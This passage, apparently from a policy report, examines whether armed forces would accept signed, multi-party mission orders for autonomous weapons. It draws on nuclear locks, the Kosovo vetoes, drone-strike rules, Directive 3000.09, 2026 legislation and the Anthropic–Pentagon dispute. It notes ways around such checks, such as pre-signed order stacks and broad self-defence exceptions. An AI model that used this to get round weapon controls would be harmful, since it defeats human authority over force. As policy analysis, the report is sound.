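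The reviews also failed to stop an American bomber from hitting the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, killing three people. The CIA had proposed bombing a Yugoslav arms agency but gave the wrong location for it, and none of the later reviews caught the mistake. Reviewers could have correctly judged the agency a proper target and still approved the bombing of the embassy.

The campaign nevertheless ended with Yugoslav forces leaving Kosovo and nineteen allies still in agreement. Officers who complained about the vetoes could not easily see any benefit to allied unity, because nobody knows whether the alliance would have split without the vetoes.

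### Strikes outside war zones

Almost every president since 2013 has changed the United States' rules for drone strikes and raids outside recognized war zones. In May 2013, President Obama required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials and lawyers from several departments reviewed proposals, and the president made the decision when they disagreed or when the target was an American.

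The rules did not cover "areas of active hostilities", so their reach depended on which places officials put in that category. The Obama administration exempted the Libyan city of Sirte for part of 2016. In March 2017, President Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia. General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded American forces in Africa, had asked that month for more flexibility and quicker decisions. Later in 2017, Trump replaced the rules with new ones that dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and let commanders approve individual strikes under plans agreed for each country.

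President Biden restored the requirement for White House approval of strikes on his first day in office in January 2021, and in October 2022 he signed permanent rules close to Obama's. In July 2021, American aircraft still attacked militants in Somalia without approval from Washington. The militants were fighting a partner force, and the Pentagon said that the regional commander already had authority to defend partners, although no American troops were with them. The commander had used an exception in the rules instead of defying them. A wide exception for self-defence can still exempt many strikes from central approval.

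Early in 2025 the second Trump administration loosened the rules again and gave commanders more power to approve strikes. That September the military began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. By June 2026 it had also killed the leader of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua inside Venezuela. *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela* (Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether that killing was murder. The dispute over these attacks is more about whether anyone could lawfully approve them than about who must approve them.

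Commanders have generally welcomed looser rules, though these give them more of the responsibility. In *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*, Maurer (2026), a retired military lawyer who considers the boat strikes illegal, discusses whom a future administration might prosecute. A signed order would make prosecution easier because it would show who had agreed to what. Knowing this, some signers would read more carefully, and others might refuse to sign anything doubtful.

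### A gate that crews accept

Air-defence crews work under a central permission every day without much complaint. Their commander sets one of three weapons control statuses:

| Status | When a crew may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a specific order |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | At any target not positively identified as friendly |

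A commander can change an air defense crew's weapons control status with a two-word message, and crews don't ask permission for each shot. In American practice, a subordinate commander may impose a stricter status but not a looser one. This is the same rule as in narrowing delegation, but without cryptography to enforce it. Crews can also see why the control exists, because the aircraft overhead often belong to their own side.

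The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, published in August 2026, proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons. A commander might set weapons free or tight in the Taiwan Strait during a war, where the targets would be large warships and civilian traffic would be light. The status would be hold in central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, and a person would have to authorize each attack. Doctrine would reserve the loosest statuses for places where telling friend from enemy is easy. The article argues that the public already trusts commanders to make this choice for human crews, and that each status has an owner who can be blamed for it.

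Officers already know the weapons control statuses and would not need to learn a new system. But the statuses do not specify a mission's purpose, its duration or the number of weapons involved, and a single commander sets them. Appealing to trust also does not reassure anyone who fears that this commander is the plotter. Weapons free is especially dangerous on land because most vehicles on a road belong to civilians, whereas an aircraft that cannot identify itself as friendly in wartime may well be hostile.

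The Patriot air-defence accidents of 2003 show that crews can accept a weapons control status and still kill friendly aircrew. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile and received no friendly identification signal from it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that they fired in self-defence and that the rules for such missiles were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. On 2 April another battery killed an American Navy pilot, Nathan White, after the system indicated an incoming ballistic missile.

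A stricter status might not have saved the Tornado, because even weapons hold permits self-defence. The exception makes sense for soldiers who believe a missile is about to kill them. A drone has no life to protect, so the signers of a mission order could omit the exception and accept losing some drones. *Machines Under Command* keeps the exception but also describes hold as requiring a person to authorize each attack. An autonomous weapon under fire could not follow both rules.

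### What seems to predict acceptance

| Control | Who held it | Did it delay fighting? | Benefit its users could see | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on weapons in Europe | The president | Never tested | Weapons could move to more bases | Resistance, then slow compliance |
| Minuteman codes from 1977 | The president and Strategic Air Command | Never tested | Fewer crews | Adoption |
| Locks on American submarines | The president | Never tested | Little | Resistance until about 1997 |
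| Locks on British weapons | The government | Never tested | None | Refusal |
| Kosovo target approval | Allied governments | Often | Allied unity, but hard to see | Compliance, with complaints and some separate missions |
| Strike rules since 2013 | The White House, at times | Often | Little | Compliance, lobbying and use of exceptions |
| Weapons control statuses | Air-defence commanders | Seldom | Fewer attacks on friendly aircraft | Acceptance |

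A visible benefit best explains why some armed forces accepted these controls. The locks in Europe and the Minuteman codes each gave a service something it wanted, while the submarine fleets saw mostly risk. Forces probably also accept controls more readily when their own chain of command runs them. Air-defence crews get their weapons control status from an officer who shares their problem, whereas Short had to wait for approval from foreign governments.

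The submarine services resisted a lock they might never have needed to open, so rare use seems to reduce resistance less than one might expect. But it does make a lock easier to live with once installed. A War on the Rocks article on limited nuclear strikes argues that permissive action links mainly guard weapons before the president authorizes their use, and that tight control conflicts with the flexibility a war requires once fighting starts. Forces that relied on signed mission orders would face that conflict every day.

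The Pentagon is impatient with slow approvals. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) describes an October 2026 memorandum that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. If they do nothing for 30 days, the applicant takes the matter to the office of the Secretary of War. The memorandum covers putting counter-drone systems into use rather than firing them, but a panel that signed missions would probably face similar pressure, because the enemy can move during a delay. Letting applicants appeal to a higher office when the panel doesn't respond would also be risky if a plotter held that office.

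Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations have no example here, and several features occur together. The strike rules were slow, came from outside the military and offered commanders little, so nobody can tell which of these commanders minded most. All the forces belonged to NATO countries whose militaries have a strong habit of obeying civilians, unlike the armies that rulers centralized because they feared coups. Successful evasion is also likely to stay secret, as the all-zero launch codes did for about fifteen years if Blair is right.

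Given those doubts, armed forces would probably accept signed mission orders reluctantly. They would probably be most willing if military officers held most of the keys and the orders brought something in return, such as permission to use autonomous weapons that politicians would otherwise forbid. In a fast war, commanders would probably comply with the letter of the rule and press for broad orders with generous exceptions for self-defence. They might also ask the panel to sign a stack of orders in advance and leave them at brigade headquarters for emergencies. The signatures would be genuine, but the brigade could then launch whenever it liked, just as Minuteman crews could have unlocked their missiles if the code was already set on their control panel.

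## Do present policies leave room for mission-level checkpoints?

No public American rule requires several people to approve an autonomous weapon's mission, but none stops the Pentagon from adding such a requirement. Its main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define that phrase.

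### What the 2023 directive requires

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on defence legislation, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads that phrase as requiring people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without requiring manual control. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate alone. On this reading, American policy already calls for a human decision at roughly the level of the mission. But a single commander can make that decision, and the weapon does not check that anyone has made it.

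The directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time and area their commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from its operator. A signed mission order also includes fields for time and area, but under the directive the same commander can both set and widen them.

The directive does require several officials to approve a new autonomous weapon. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. All three must agree at each stage, so any one of them can block the weapon. In an urgent military need, however, any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to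 waive the review, in which case the agreement of two officials is enough instead of the usual four.

Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting one of these waivers, explaining why it did so and how long it expects the waiver to last. The committees can object, but the weapon may already be in use by the time they are notified.

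Whether a weapon needs the senior review can depend on how its operator chooses targets. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt, if it is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The drones at the bridge would therefore need the review, because their order permits attacks on any military truck in the area. The drones would not need it if an operator had to select a particular column of trucks first. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming attacks.

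These rules mainly guard against weapons doing something their commanders did not intend. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target. If a general sent drones to attack the police guarding a broadcaster, the attack would be intended, so the directive's technical safeguards would not prevent it, although other laws forbid it. The directive also does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to unarmed robots that blocked the doors of a parliament.

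The Pentagon could still add a mission-level checkpoint without rewriting the directive. Commanders must use each autonomous weapon in line with its approved training, doctrine and procedures, and the officials who review a new drone could require those procedures to include signed orders. The checkpoint would have to be quick, though. Under the directive, reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", and a drone that waited for signatures during most of a battle would be of little use.

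### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

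The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. Congress may know more, because an earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A panel of officers could probably fit this definition if the Pentagon designated its members, but a judge or legislator who held a required key would fit less easily. The word "lawful" might help a signer who refused an illegal order, but nothing in the memorandum requires that person's signature before a weapon can be used.

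It does require AI systems to be controllable, which means people can monitor them and take corrective action when needed. A force could meet this requirement during a test with good communications and still have no control over a jammed drone in battle.

People outside the Pentagon disagree about what the update should cover. CSIS wants it to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon. This matters for a mission-level checkpoint because a signature that binds only drones would not stop the same software from sending human pilots to the same targets. *Trump's AI mandate*, a September opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that better definitions would not be enough and that the Pentagon should hard-code human control. That is closer to a signed order, in which the weapon itself enforces the limit.

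### What Congress has drafted

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules on 10 June in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its actions, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

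The association's account mentions no requirement for a second person to authorize a mission. The committee seems to have cared more that a human remain responsible. The records could still help after a coup or an unlawful attack, if investigators could get them from whoever had won.

The requirement for supervision may also be hard to apply to drones that lose contact. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which the committee partly absorbed, calls for the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force "when appropriate given system design". Lawyers could argue that this qualification exempts a jammed drone. It might be better to treat the expiry time in a signed order as a form of termination, because it works without a link.

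Two other provisions address the worries about coups more directly. The committee's draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That would make it illegal for a drone to follow opposition leaders around Washington, but a commander willing to break the law could still send one. The committee based much of its text on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which also included an outside check. For any weapon that no human continuously monitors, the defense secretary would have to notify the defense committees and allow 30 days for objections, according to PolicyRisk's *S4707* (2026). This resembles the existing review of new weapons more than a mission-level checkpoint, since no commander could wait 30 days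 to send drones to a ford.

Basumallik and colleagues report that the shorter House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force. A mission order with a single signature would meet the requirement to identify who authorized it.

Neither version had become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still working on the bill. The House had passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). A Senate motion to take up the committee's version failed that month with a vote of 50 to 46 in favour, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The final bill may therefore differ a great deal from both versions.

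### One headquarters for the drones

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganizing the forces that such rules would govern. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also promised to move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

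This promise mainly concerns buying and improving equipment, although it sounds like both central control and mission command. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and companies to adapt drones together in quick cycles instead of waiting for the Pentagon's usual purchasing process. A captain who can choose a better drone does not necessarily gain more freedom to decide where to send it.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The planning team was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December and discuss new legal authorities with Congress by the end of the month. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its initial operating capability by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense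 secretary can delegate his existing authorities. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would permit a similar command.

A single headquarters could make signed orders much easier to introduce. It could require every manufacturer to use the same order format and signature check, and train officers from all the services to use them. But the checkpoint would offer little protection unless a separate organization held some of the keys.

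Frequent changes to the drones would also be a problem for orders that name a software version. If the armed forces used 50 types of drone and updated each one every week, they would issue 2,600 new versions a year, and each would invalidate any order that named the old one. The directive handles a similar problem by requiring a new senior review only when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. Signers could likewise accept any version that an independent testing office had signed, though the people in that office would then need oversight too.

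### A veto held by a company

A recent dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is evidence of how the Pentagon responds to limits from outside the chain of command. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons.

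The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology firm. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court, where early rulings in March and April were split.

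Officials presented the safeguards as unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Newswav, *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*). If so, the practical disagreement was about who should enforce the limits. Senator Chris Coons's office sided with the company, calling the Pentagon's conduct an attempt to "blacklist and discriminate against" firms that insisted on safeguards.

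The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable, or materially modify an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated aim is to protect soldiers who may rely on the system. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

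This ban does not rule out a signing panel, since officers, judges and legislators are neither companies nor adversaries. It would stop a drone manufacturer from holding a required key or keeping its own off-switch. That would remove one possible check on a president who misuses the armed forces, but it would also make it harder for a company executive to paralyse those forces or seize control of them, which is another route to a coup that Davidson and colleagues fear.

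Officials might oppose a judge's key for some of the same reasons that they opposed Anthropic's safeguards. The White House attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. A company has no place in that chain, and a judge, despite having public authority, does not command troops and could delay a mission without having to answer for its failure. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon would be much more willing to accept military signers than judges. But it is weaker evidence about judges than about companies, because Anthropic wanted to exclude whole categories of use, while a panel would examine one mission at a time.

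### Britain, Australia, Ukraine and China

In other countries, different people would approve missions. Britain has opposed weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" since 2022, a phrase about as flexible as the American one. Before troops are used at home, a civil authority must normally request help and a defence minister must agree. A drone could enforce this by requiring both signatures. For operations abroad, the prime minister can send forces without a vote in Parliament, so there is no second approval for drones to enforce.

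Australia has a more elaborate arrangement for violence within the country that the police cannot handle. The prime minister, the defence minister and the attorney-general must normally all agree before the governor-general calls out the armed forces. In a sudden emergency, the prime minister can act alone, or the other two can act together if nobody can reach the prime minister. This is close to threshold approval, with a fallback for lost contact. It would protect well against a rogue minister, but a prime minister who planned a coup could declare an emergency and bypass the other two. The United States requires less, because the Insurrection Act lets the president alone decide to use troops at home in some circumstances.

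Australia's general policy could also accommodate a signed order. In a 2019 paper for United Nations talks, Australia described control over autonomous weapons as a series of measures, from design and legal review through training, rules of engagement and targeting. A signed order would add one more measure just before the mission.

Britain and Australia would also have to ask who controls the keys in weapons they buy from abroad. In 2025 some European politicians worried that the United States could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries, although the American programme office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. That fear would be much more reasonable with a drone that trusted only American keys. Allies would probably insist on replacing the keys with their own, just as the Pentagon insists that its suppliers must not be able to disable its systems.

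Ukraine depends more heavily on the initiative of small units. It created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, but many brigades still run their own drones, and units can buy new equipment with points they earn for confirmed hits. A brigade could approve its crews' limits for the day without much disruption, but a corps panel that had to approve every short flight would soon fall behind. Ukraine has also needed a foreign government's approval to use some weapons. Until November 2024, the United States did not let it fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Ukraine's own long-range drones did not need that permission, which gave it another reason to build more of them.

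China's army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. Its highest command is the party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Commanders share the leadership of larger units with political commissars, and party committees make the major decisions, although officers can act first in an emergency. Giving the commander and the commissar each one key would suit this system.

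But those two keys would protect the party from a disloyal officer without restraining its leader, Xi, because both officers ultimately answer to him. China's military press has complained for about a decade that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or deal with surprises. The country's leaders want more initiative from officers whose loyalty they also monitor closely. Drones that obeyed only signed orders might appeal to them as a way to get more fighting power without trusting more officers.

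### Would limits make commanders more confident?

Burak Oktenli argues that enforceable limits let commanders use autonomy with confidence. If he is right, commanders might want signed orders even where no policy requires them.

Suppose an autonomous mission has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, such as an attack on friendly troops, and a disaster would mean a loss of 200 points. The expected loss is 2 points, so a careful commander would not send the drones on a mission worth less than that. Now suppose signed limits cut the chance of disaster to 0.2 per cent, but the delay reduces the mission's value by a fifth.

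| Value of the mission | Expected result without signed limits | Expected result with signed limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −1 | 0.4 |
| 5 points | 3 | 3.6 |
| 8 points | 6 | 6 |
| 20 points | 18 | 15.6 |

The limits make the least valuable mission worth attempting and improve the second. For missions worth more than 8 points, the delay does more harm than the added safety does good. A commander with many routine missions might therefore welcome signed limits, while one trying to stop a breakthrough would want to bypass them. The argument for limits also fails if they do little to prevent disasters. For example, a boundary can keep drones away from a friendly battalion only if the battalion stays on its own side.

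Lost keys would be a nuisance but a familiar one, since American military personnel already carry smart cards that can sign documents. If 1,000 captains held keys for drones and 1 per cent lost their devices each month, the armed forces would have to cancel and replace ten keys a month. Each affected company would need someone else to sign for its drones in the meantime. Drones out of contact would not receive the cancellation, which is a good reason to keep each captain's limits narrow and short-lived.

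Distrust is harder to fix with better equipment. Commanders may suspect that headquarters will use the checkpoint to micromanage them, or that signers will refuse risky missions to protect their careers. People who fear a coup worry instead that signers will approve whatever their superiors want. A panel could publish its average response time and number of refusals after a war, but neither figure would show whether its decisions were right.

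Current Pentagon leaders seem to worry most about delay. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which includes the phrase "speed wins" and ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". But Congress has required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI and to report by 31 January 2027. The report must include a strategy for guardrails that maintain human decision-making and prevent misuse. Signed mission orders would fit that requirement, but the committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and by the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.
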